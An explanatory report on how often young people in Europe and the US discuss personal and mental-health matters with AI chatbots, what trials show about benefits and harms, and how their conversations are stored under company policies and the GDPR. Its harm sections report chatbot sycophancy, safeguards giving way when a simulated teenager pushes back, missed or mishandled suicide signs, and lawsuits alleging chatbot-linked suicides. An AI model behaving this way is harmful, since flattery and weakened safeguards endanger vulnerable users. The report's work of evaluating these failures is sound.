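| once | 57 | 32 | 19 |
| once a month | 46 | 20 | 8 |
| once a week | 28 | 11 | – |
| once a day | 14 | 4 | – |

The first column comes from Ipsos BVA's question about frequency, the second from Common Sense Media's survey and the third from RAND's. In both American surveys, more than a third of the people counted in the headline figure use chatbots this way less than once a month.

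Frequency also changes the meaning of the rapid growth that RAND reported. In a similar survey a year earlier, 13.1% had used AI for mental health advice, which is the "one in eight" that The Next Web compared with the European figure. The later 19.2% is an increase of more than 40%. But HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025) reports that 65.5% of the earlier users sought advice monthly, and according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, only 42.8% of the later ones did so at least monthly. As shares of all young people, that is

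- 0.131 × 65.5 = 8.6% in the earlier survey
- 0.192 × 42.8 = 8.2% in the later one

The share who do this every month hardly changed, though with about 1,000 people in each survey, a change of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Nearly all the measured growth came from people who do this less often.

Some of the difference may come from one extra word in the later survey's question. The earlier survey, described in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (McBain, 2025), asked about advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and the later one added "stressed". That addition could matter because, in France, stress is the most common of the four occasions for asking AI for personal advice.

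McBain's figures also suggest that roughly 4% of all young Americans asked for such advice at least once a week at the time. Of the 112 users in that sample, 38 did so. Another three had just said they asked for such advice, but answered "never" when asked how often. A few respondents in any survey contradict themselves like this, and they affect the results more when the group is small.

### Who answered

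In almost every survey, older respondents report more personal use. Pew Research Center found 12% among American teenagers, and a few months later its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gave about 20% for young adults. In RAND's survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high among 18- to 21-year-olds as among 12- to 14-year-olds. A survey that stops at age 17 will therefore have a lower result than one that continues to 25, even if the questions are the same.

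In CRÉDOC's survey, 25% of people aged 25 to 39 had an emotional relationship to AI, a slightly higher share than among 15- to 24-year-olds.

Results by sex differ between the surveys. In the United States, the odds of asking for mental health advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. Ipsos BVA found practically no difference in France, and the Canadian poll found the same among 16- to 24-year-olds. Perhaps more girls answered yes to the American question because it mentions only feelings, while the French items include conflicts and insults. This is a guess, because the published French report doesn't break down each item by sex.

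Recruitment methods matter too. Pew used KnowledgePanel, an American panel that Ipsos recruits by selecting home addresses at random. People can't volunteer for it, so keen internet users are less likely to be overrepresented than on an ordinary access panel.

But Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents, and in RAND's survey 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. A teenager might not admit to it on a questionnaire that a parent had passed on, so Pew's 12% could be too low. Pew's teenagers did not hide everything, though, since 64% said they use chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager does.

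The Jed Foundation's sample is less suitable for a national estimate because it consists of pupils at schools and districts enrolled with the charity (The Jed Foundation, 2026). Schools may join because they are worried about their pupils' mental health. According to NPR, 90% of these pupils had used a chatbot, compared with about two thirds in the Common Sense Media survey. Both surveys start at age 9, so the charity probably reached pupils unusually keen on chatbots or used a broader definition of chatbot use. The charity's figure of "more than half" is similar to the European results but only weakly supports them.

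The Canadian pollsters did not tell people the survey's topic beforehand, which kept them from joining because the subject interested them. However, the 14% total for all ages includes about 4% who had used a mental health app without being sure that it contained AI.

The question may also have missed some people who use general-purpose chatbots. Its examples were a chatbot that talks about one's mood and a mood tracker, with no mention of a product such as ChatGPT. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports that 69% of young people in the United States who use AI for their mental health choose tools not designed for that purpose.

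These differences between samples probably matter less than the differences between questions. The three French surveys from January 2026 all used online quota samples, but their results still ranged from 22% to 48%.

### Lonely people with busy social lives

CRÉDOC found that people who have an emotional relationship with AI are more than twice as likely as others to feel alone always or often. Yet they see friends and family in person more often than average, and are more likely to feel that they belong to several communities, such as a hobby group or a religious one. People who describe AI as a lover are no more likely than the general population to be single or to live alone.

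Hoibian concludes that a lack of contact does not drive people to AI, and suggests that the quality of their relationships matters more. The answers about conflict provide some evidence for this. Between 47% and 68% of users, depending on the kind of relationship they had with AI, said there was currently a lot of tension with people close to them and that discussions quickly turned sour, compared with about 20% of people without such a relationship. Some users may go to a chatbot to understand a quarrel, and others to complain about it without anyone repeating what they said.

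Age could explain part of this pattern. CRÉDOC compared users with the rest of the population aged 15 and over, and users are much younger on average. Young people usually go out with friends more often than pensioners do, whether or not they talk to AI. A comparison within one age group would show whether users have more active social lives than other people their age. CRÉDOC also asked about insomnia, back pain, headaches, nervousness and depression, and found that 17% of people with at least four of these complaints had an emotional relationship with AI, compared with 6% of people with none. This link also needs to be checked within one age group.

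Common Sense Media's survey covers a narrower age range, so age is less of a problem there. Among AI users who feel lonely at least sometimes, 45% have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never feel lonely. The gap is similar between children who find it hard to make friends (48%) and those who don't (31%). This doesn't necessarily contradict CRÉDOC's finding, because a child can see classmates every day and still find it hard to make friends.

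In France, 39% of people with an AI friend and 54% of those with an AI lover told CRÉDOC that the relationship matters a lot to them. A quarter of the American children who discuss their feelings with AI sometimes feel that it understands them better than most people do.

### What the companies' records show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas chatbot companies can analyse the conversations themselves. The companies' figures for personal use are much lower. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, OpenAI's researchers used software to sort a large sample of messages by subject. They found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. A few months earlier, Anthropic had analysed about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and classified 2.9% as emotional, a category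 that included relationship advice, coaching, counselling and companionship.

These percentages are shares of messages or conversations, whereas surveys count people. Suppose 100 students each send ChatGPT 100 messages a month, mostly about coursework, and 40 of them send five messages each about a personal problem. Only 200 of the 10,000 messages, or 2%, are personal, even though 40% of the students sent them. Heavy use for work or study can therefore make the personal share small even when many of the same people also ask about personal problems.

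According to OpenAI, about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If 1.9% of those were personal, that is about 340 million messages a week, or about two per user over a month. If each personal conversation took five messages, up to 42% of users could have had one that month. The share could be far lower if a few people had very long conversations every night, so the records are compatible with a wide range of survey results.

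They are harder to reconcile with very frequent use. Of the French AI users, 16% said they talk to AI about their personal lives or ask it for advice at least once a day. Even if each of them sent only one such message a day and the other users sent none, the average would be 1.1 personal messages per user per week, more than twice the figure for ChatGPT.

OpenAI studied adults worldwide at an earlier date and left out users who said they were under 18. Its categories are also narrower than the survey question, so a request for help with a text message to an ex-boyfriend may count as writing, and a question about sleep as health. Still, some French respondents probably overstated how often they confide in chatbots, or read the question broadly.

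### How many young people do it regularly

Common Sense Media and Ipsos BVA have the best figures for regular personal use, because both asked directly how often it happens and neither limited the question to mental health. Common Sense Media put use at least once a week at 11% in the United States, and Ipsos BVA put it at 28% in France.

The American figure is probably too low for young people as a whole, because it includes 9-year-olds and nobody over 17. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, the share who have ever discussed feelings or problems with AI is about 1.4 times the overall share. If weekly use rises in the same proportion, it would be about 15% in that age group.

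The French figure is probably too high, because the same question also produced a total of 57% instead of 48%. Reducing the figure in the same proportion gives 24%. This leaves a range of about 10% to 25%, lower for schoolchildren and higher for people in their early twenties. Given the company records, the lower half of the range seems more likely.

By the same reasoning, between a fifth and two fifths of young people use AI for personal matters at least once a month. Far fewer use it specifically for mental health advice, about 8% a month in RAND's survey. None of these estimates comes from Germany or Ireland, where Ipsos BVA found much more personal use than in France, so regular use there could be higher.

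## Does confiding in a chatbot help or harm?

A single questionnaire can't measure how AI use affects young Europeans' mental health, although the title of Ipsos BVA's published report refers to its "impact". To measure that, the company would have had to follow the same people over time or, better, randomly assign some to use a chatbot and others not to. In randomized experiments with adults, a few weeks of talking to a general-purpose chatbot made little difference, on average, to how people felt. There is hardly any such evidence for teenagers, and in tests with simulated teenagers, recent chatbots still often miss signs of danger.

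Of the 1,000 French respondents Ipsos BVA surveyed, 55% agreed that using AI can isolate them from others, 47% that it can weaken their well-being, and 51% that it can help people feel better. At least 6% must believe both that AI can isolate them and that it can help people feel better, and these beliefs are compatible. When respondents weighed the advantages of talking to AI about their personal lives against the risks, about a third saw more advantages, about a third saw more risks, and the rest saw as many of each. These answers are poor evidence of what chatbots do to people, because a 13-year-old may have such a view from experience, from a friend or from a lesson at school.

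### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and a difference at the end probably comes from what they did. In a survey, people have chosen for themselves whether to use AI. Anxious people are more likely to ask it for advice, whatever the advice does to them, so a difference between users and non-users may have existed beforehand.

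The best-known trial is a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each received $100 for completing the study, according to its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers gave some participants a personal topic to discuss each day, such as what they were most grateful for, gave others impersonal topics, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke.

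Participants given personal topics ended the month lonelier than those who chose their own, by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both differences were tiny, and they faded among people who talked for longer. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little across all groups. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes could be due to the holidays or the season.

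News coverage of the trial often focused on another result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have talked more because of it. Use was also low, with an average of only 5.3 minutes a day and less than half an hour for the heaviest user.

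Several larger or more specialised trials followed. Two came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested warmer and colder versions of a chatbot, and *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that agree with the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested chatbots that had personal details about the user. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included a group that used no chatbot.

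| Trial | Adults | What they did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Talked to ChatGPT daily for 4 weeks | Other topics; text or voice |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | Talked to a version of Llama every weekday for 4 weeks, or only once | Warmer and colder versions; political topics |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | Talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, work or relationships | Talking to it about hobbies |
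| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations with GPT-4o over 3 weeks | Agreeing, neutral and challenging versions; no chatbot |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Asked for relationship advice for 15–20 minutes a day over 5 days | Versions with and without personal information |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | Had 9 sessions with ChatGPT or a therapy app over 3 weeks | No chatbot |

Most of these trials found no lasting effect on well-being. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, about three quarters of those who received personal advice said two to three weeks later that they had followed it. Yet they felt no better than people who had chatted about their hobbies, and immediately after the conversation they felt slightly worse. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than talking to nobody. Kirk and colleagues compared a month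 of regular use with a single conversation and found no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues is more encouraging. Depression scores fell more in the ChatGPT group than in the group without a chatbot, by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. However, there was no significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who know they are getting help tend to report improvement. The trial was small, with 60 people in one group and 43 in the other, so it is only weak evidence that ChatGPT relieves depression.

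These results may not fully apply to the young people in the survey. The participants were adults, mostly healthy enough to take part in paid research, and they talked about subjects the researchers had set. Most used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-5 five months before Ipsos BVA's fieldwork. The survey's respondents had also chosen to ask a chatbot for advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares short conversations with an AI and with a person. It found that the AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, though talking to it shifted later preferences towards AI even among those who hadn't. Trials that assign people to a chatbot may therefore underestimate the benefit to those who seek one out.

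An average effect close to zero can also mean that some people benefit while others are harmed. Rare harm is especially easy to miss. If regular use seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely include no such case.

### Chatbots built for therapy

Chatbots designed to treat mental health problems have produced larger improvements. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, which researchers at the American university had been developing since 2019 with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report recruiting 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The 106 people in the treatment group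 could use Therabot as much as they wanted for four weeks, while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list.

After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety. In the group at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures measure the change among Therabot's users rather than the difference from the waiting list, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway, and people often join a trial when they feel particularly bad. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. Still, Therabot's results were much better than those of any of the general-purpose chatbots.

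Other evidence for therapy chatbots is weaker or covers only short periods. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), Hull, Zhang and colleagues followed 299 American adults who used a model trained for mental health. Depression and anxiety fell considerably within ten weeks, but 57% of the participants belonged to a group that didn't respond to treatment. The study had no comparison group, and Slingshot AI, the company behind the model, took part in the research. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that apply a standard form of psychotherapy. They consistently reduced depression in the short term, but the results for anxiety were mixed. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials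 in which symptoms improved at first but there was no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

These products differ from the ones Ipsos BVA named in its questions. Therabot's developers trained it on examples of good therapeutic practice, and during the trial they checked its conversations and were ready to step in. Nobody monitors conversations this way when a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for advice. The therapy app in the study by Kuta and colleagues did no better than ChatGPT, but the groups were too small to reveal a moderate difference, and only 39% of the app group completed all their sessions.

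### Few trials with young people

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish with university students, the trial participants closest in age to the survey's older respondents. Students who used the app felt a little less lonely and had a stronger sense of belonging. The trial couldn't rule out that some of this came from having something supportive to do rather than from the app's content. Flourish also encourages offline contact with other people, so the results are a poor guide to ChatGPT's effects.

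There is even less evidence on teenagers. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed randomised trials with adolescents and young adults and wrote that questions remain about how well chatbots deal with the particular problems of these age groups. Many of the chatbots in older trials follow a script or pick from prepared answers. Kuta and colleagues point out that a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots, which write their own replies, as ChatGPT does.

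German researchers are developing a chatbot for young people with depression. In September 2026, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues reported on its sessions with artificial users, which clinical experts then assessed, in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*. They had not yet tested it on patients. Such caution is sensible, but many teenagers already use general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested in this way.

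### How a chatbot might help

The best-supported benefit is immediate relief. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) cites a study in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness as much as talking to a person, and more than watching online videos. Even brief relief can help, since someone who can't sleep at two in the morning may only need to calm down. Dartmouth reports that people used Therabot more at times such as the middle of the night. This fits the most common reason French personal users gave for turning to AI, which was that it is always available.

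The pleasure of these conversations seems to wear off, though. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how engaging they found the chatbot, from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth.

A chatbot may also help someone prepare for a difficult conversation. A student who has to tell her parents that she is failing her course could try out different openings, ask how they might react, and start again without embarrassment. This is plausible, but none of the trials tested it. People do seem to follow chatbots' advice. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 70.5% of those who discussed relationships said they had done so. Whether the real conversation goes better depends partly on how well the chatbot plays the parents, because if it is too agreeable, the student will be unprepared for an argument.

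Finally, a chatbot could be a first step towards professional care. Kuta and colleagues see a role for chatbots among people who are waiting for therapy, can't afford it or don't need intensive treatment. They cite research showing that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help, and that waiting times average more than three months. People are also more willing to reveal sadness when they think they are talking to a computer. But the trials mostly measured mood, loneliness and attachment, so they provide little evidence on whether users later saw a professional.

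### How a chatbot might harm

One suspected cause of harm is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to short exchanges, and people like to hear that they are right. If a boy describes a quarrel with his best friend, the chatbot has only his side of the story and may encourage him to end a friendship that an apology could have repaired.

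In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 adults discussed a personal situation with either an agreeing or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the agreeing version expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. In their three-week trial, participants with the agreeing version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version), but they didn't spend less time with other people. In another experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeing version over the other two, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. This gives companies a reason to offer it.

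Myra Cheng, who worked on this research, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, although friction can be good for a relationship. Her colleague Dan Jurafsky called sycophancy a safety issue that needs regulation. Their team also found that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its answer with "wait a minute", so developers can reduce sycophancy.

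Another worry is that chatbots take the place of people. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session. After five days, those who used the standard version or one that remembered earlier conversations had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. A third group, whose chatbot had information from a questionnaire, had not. This difference makes the effect hard to explain. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so some of the change may also come from answering the same questions twice.

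Kirk and colleagues also found signs of attachment. People who talked to the warmer versions of the chatbot were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their conversations ended, and those who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics. Over the month, participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot but felt less understood by it.

Attachment does not always last. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again after about a year, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The trials suggest that a few weeks of using a chatbot can change how people feel about asking others for advice, but they don't show that people see less of their friends as a result.

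### How current chatbots answer distressed teenagers

The most serious worry is that a chatbot may miss a hint about suicide from a young person in danger, or may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply when the user insists. Researchers can test this by having a language model play the user, without putting anyone at risk.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is the largest test of this kind. The researchers work at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and at Stanford University. Twelve American clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager in more than 32,000 conversations with 18 chatbots. Another model checked the replies against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot responded to signs of self-harm and whether it avoided giving a diagnosis. The researchers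 ran every scenario with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

| Failures across the 18 chatbots (%) | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43 | 25 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or failing to discourage it | 54 | 15 |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26 | 5 |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56 | 22 |
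| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52 | 52 |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75 | about 75 |

Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best, failing 14% of the criteria, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, failing 62%. With it, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 44% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The instruction worked well against behaviour it explicitly forbade, such as romantic role play, but it didn't help chatbots respond to a teenager who only hinted at suicide.

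These rates are higher than those for single conversations because Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario. Each scenario had several versions, for example one with a teenager who accepts help and one with a teenager who refuses it. In individual conversations without the instruction, the failure rate was about 20% when the teenager accepted help and 24% when the teenager refused it.

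The same method showed that safeguards weaken within a conversation when a teenager pushes back. The researchers copied a conversation up to the point where the chatbot set a limit, then continued one copy with a teenager who accepted the limit and another with one who pushed back. Without the instruction, pushing back raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for mental health diagnoses and for help with substance misuse, and by about 10 points for advice on medication. The conversations had at most 20 exchanges, so the test can't show what happens over weeks of daily use.

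Chatbots sometimes failed even when they had apparently detected the danger. Several chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply. When this reasoning mentioned the risk but left out some of the necessary steps, 58% of the replies failed, almost as many as when it didn't mention the risk (66%). When it included every step, only 14% failed. The chatbots usually left out a step because the teenager had already refused help. A good counsellor would respect the refusal but ask again later.

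No real teenagers took part in the test or checked whether the simulated ones were believable, and the researchers left conversations in several languages for future work. They also connected to the models directly, so the test would have missed any protections for minors that companies add in their own apps. The model that judged the replies usually agreed with clinicians about which criteria applied, but agreed less closely about how good the replies were.

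Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products instead. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, simulated 960 conversations between chatbots and six invented people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. They counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as playing down the danger or agreeing that things were hopeless. The companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 per conversation. Among the general-purpose chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, GPT-5.5 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 4.5, a figure calculated from the published averages.

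Even with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, nearly half of the conversations contained at least one harmful behaviour. Another language model, GPT-5.4, counted these behaviours, and the human experts reviewed its definitions but not its individual decisions. Still, differences this large between chatbots are unlikely to come from the judging alone, which makes it more regrettable that Ipsos BVA's published results don't show which chatbot respondents used. Neither of the two tests included Copilot, one of the three products in Ipsos BVA's questions.

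Both teams chose dangerous situations, which are much rarer in ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues examined GPT-4o's advice to their adult participants and judged 0.09% of its messages potentially harmful. A filter blocked these messages, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants.

### Users in crisis and the court cases

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). With roughly 800 million users, that would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported how often several of its models gave the desired response in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Google had not published a comparable figure on Gemini's users by May 2026.

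The 0.15% figure measures how many people bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, not whether the conversation made things better or worse. It also covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be quite different.

Some families believe that a chatbot contributed to a death. In its story about the survey, Reuters mentioned a lawsuit in which a Florida man's family alleges that Google's Gemini contributed to his paranoia and suicide. Liao and colleagues cite a BBC report that a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself. Most of the well-known cases involve teenagers.

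A lawsuit presents one side's allegations, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. Together with the safety tests, these cases make it credible that a chatbot can do grave harm to a vulnerable person. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. There is also no count of people whom a chatbot helped when they were in distress, although Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide.

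### What clinicians think

Ludwig Franke Föyen, a psychologist at the Karolinska Institutet, told Reuters that the survey's results didn't surprise him. He said that current language models can give high-quality answers, and that even licensed professionals may struggle to tell AI-generated advice from that of human experts. Kuta and colleagues likewise report that therapists who had to distinguish transcripts of human therapists from transcripts of chatbots were right only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

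Franke Föyen thinks AI can offer information and support, but becomes a problem when someone turns to a chatbot instead of a parent, a friend or a professional. The survey can't show how common that is. The reasons French personal users gave suggest that most are not replacing a psychologist with AI, but some may be replacing a friend.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, sees more potential. He told Dartmouth that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Without a chatbot, most of those patients may get no help at all. The trial's first author, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, is more cautious, saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Both were talking about a chatbot that specialists had built for therapy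 and were supervising, while the young people in the survey mostly use chatbots that were not built for therapy and that no specialist supervises.

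## What happens to what they tell the chatbot?

The company behind the chatbot stores users' conversations, can usually train new models on them unless the user refuses, and may let employees or contractors read some of them. European law gives health information special protection, but the professional secrecy rules that bind doctors don't apply to chatbots. Two thirds of French respondents said they don't know what happens to the information people give to AI.

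### What young people know and believe

Only 32% of French respondents told Ipsos BVA that they know what happens to the information they give chatbots, and 7% said they know completely. The share who said they know rises from 20% among 11- and 12-year-olds to about 40% from age 19. It is 38% among boys and young men and 26% among girls and young women, a statistically significant difference.

Respondents elsewhere were more confident, at 46% in Germany and Ireland and 37% in Sweden, according to the sponsors' infographic. The sponsors label the French 32% as the share who "consider themselves well informed", which is a different question, but the number and the heading above it match the question about what happens to the data.

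Of the respondents who ask AI for personal advice, 44% say they know where their information goes, compared with about 21% of other respondents (calculated from the overall figure). The 56% who don't know, about 266 people, make up more than a quarter of all the French respondents.

Some of the 32% who said they know what happens to their words may be wrong, because Ipsos BVA didn't test them. The answers about trust suggest that many respondents hadn't thought much about this. When people talk to AI about their personal lives, 56% trust it at least partly to keep what they say secret, and 51% to make sure that nobody uses it. At least 19% of respondents therefore have some trust that nobody uses their words while admitting that they don't know what happens to them. Fewer people trust AI fully, with 22% doing so for secrecy and 17% for use.

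It is not unreasonable to partly trust a chatbot to keep a secret. A 13-year-old may mean that ChatGPT won't tell the rest of the class, which is true. But it is wrong to believe that nobody uses what people type, at least with most free chatbots on their default settings.

Most French respondents (60%) feel well informed about the risks of AI, though only 12% feel very well informed. Personal users are more likely to feel well informed (70%) than the others (51%). At least 28% of respondents feel well informed about the risks but don't know what happens to the data. Respondents can honestly give both answers, because the risks of AI also include bad advice and dependence. Still, feeling informed is a poor guide to whether someone knows what a company does with their messages.

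Three quarters would like to know more about what AI does with their information, and 73% about what they should avoid telling it. Saying yes in a survey is easy, so these figures probably overstate how many would read about the subject.

### One message in ChatGPT

Suppose Manon, a fictional 15-year-old in Lyon, opens ChatGPT at midnight and writes that she has had three panic attacks this month, always before maths, and that her mother doesn't know. Companies often change how they handle such messages. The description that follows is based on OpenAI's privacy policy and help pages from early 2026.

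OpenAI stored the conversation in Manon's account until she deleted it. If she had the memory function on, ChatGPT could also use a saved note about the panic attacks, or the old conversation itself, when she asked about something else months later. That would spare her from explaining everything again, but a brother who borrowed her tablet to ask about revision might get an answer that mentioned her panic attacks. She had to delete the saved note separately from the conversation.

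OpenAI could also use the message to train future models, unless Manon had switched off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Switching it off affected only later conversations. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts text better. The finished model doesn't store Manon's message as a file, but researchers have shown that models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word.

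Authorised OpenAI employees and contractors could also read the message, for purposes such as investigating abuse, answering support requests and improving the company's models. The chance that anyone would read a particular message was small, because users send billions every day. Manon's mother could not read her daughter's conversations even if their accounts were linked, but OpenAI could then alert her to signs of acute distress.

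In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as mental health. These are the company's own commitments, and the one for minors depends on identifying them correctly, so a 15-year-old who has given a false date of birth may still see advertisements.

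If Manon deleted the conversation, OpenAI promised to remove it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. The legal exception applied in May 2025, when a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted. That obligation lasted until September. In January 2026, a judge confirmed that OpenAI had to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduces articles and weren't seeking personal information, but the users had no say in the matter.

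Google's rules for Gemini differed in several ways:

| Early 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps a conversation | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can change this |
| How to refuse training | Switch off a separate setting | Switch off the saving of activity, which is on by default for adults |
| Temporary conversations | Up to 30 days, no training | Up to 72 hours, no training |
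| Exceptions to deletion | Legal and security reasons | Conversations that a reviewer has seen: up to 3 years, without a link to the account |

Gemini deleted old conversations automatically, which suits people who never open their settings. But once a reviewer had looked at a conversation, the user could no longer have the reviewed copy deleted. Google warned users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which is sound advice but hard to follow for someone who wants to discuss something confidential.

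### What European law protects

Chatbot companies that serve people in the European Union must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Three are relevant to chatbots: the company needs the data to provide a service the user has agreed to, the user has consented, or the company has a "legitimate interest". A legitimate interest is a reasonable purpose of the company's own that isn't outweighed by the rights of the people concerned.

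The rules are stricter for health information and for some other subjects, such as sexual orientation and religion. Companies may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Health information includes mental health, so it covers Manon's account of her panic attacks. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the category broadly. In October 2024, it ruled that customers' orders from an online pharmacy can count, even for medicines sold without a prescription.

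The most obvious exception is explicit consent, where the person has clearly agreed to this particular use of their health data. Another covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves, which Manon hasn't done by typing it into a private conversation. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, yet OpenAI named it in its European privacy policy as its basis for training models. It is hard to see how that alone could justify training on a message like hers, unless the company filters out the health information first.

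A child can't always give consent alone. The GDPR sets the age at 16 for online services and lets each country lower it to 13, so the four countries in the survey have three different limits:

| Country | Age for consenting alone | Survey respondents below it |
|---|---|---|
| France | 15 | 11–14 |
| Germany | 16 | 11–15 |
| Sweden | 13 | 11–12 |
| Ireland | 16 | 11–15 |

Manon can therefore consent by herself in France, where younger children must consent together with their parents. A classmate who moved to Germany would need a parent's agreement until 16.

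These limits protect children only when a company relies on consent. If it relies on legitimate interest, it doesn't have to ask the child or the parents, but the GDPR requires it to weigh its interest against the user's rights, with particular care when the user is a child. Users of any age can also ask for a copy of their data, ask the company to delete it, object to its use, and complain to the national authority, which in France is CNIL.

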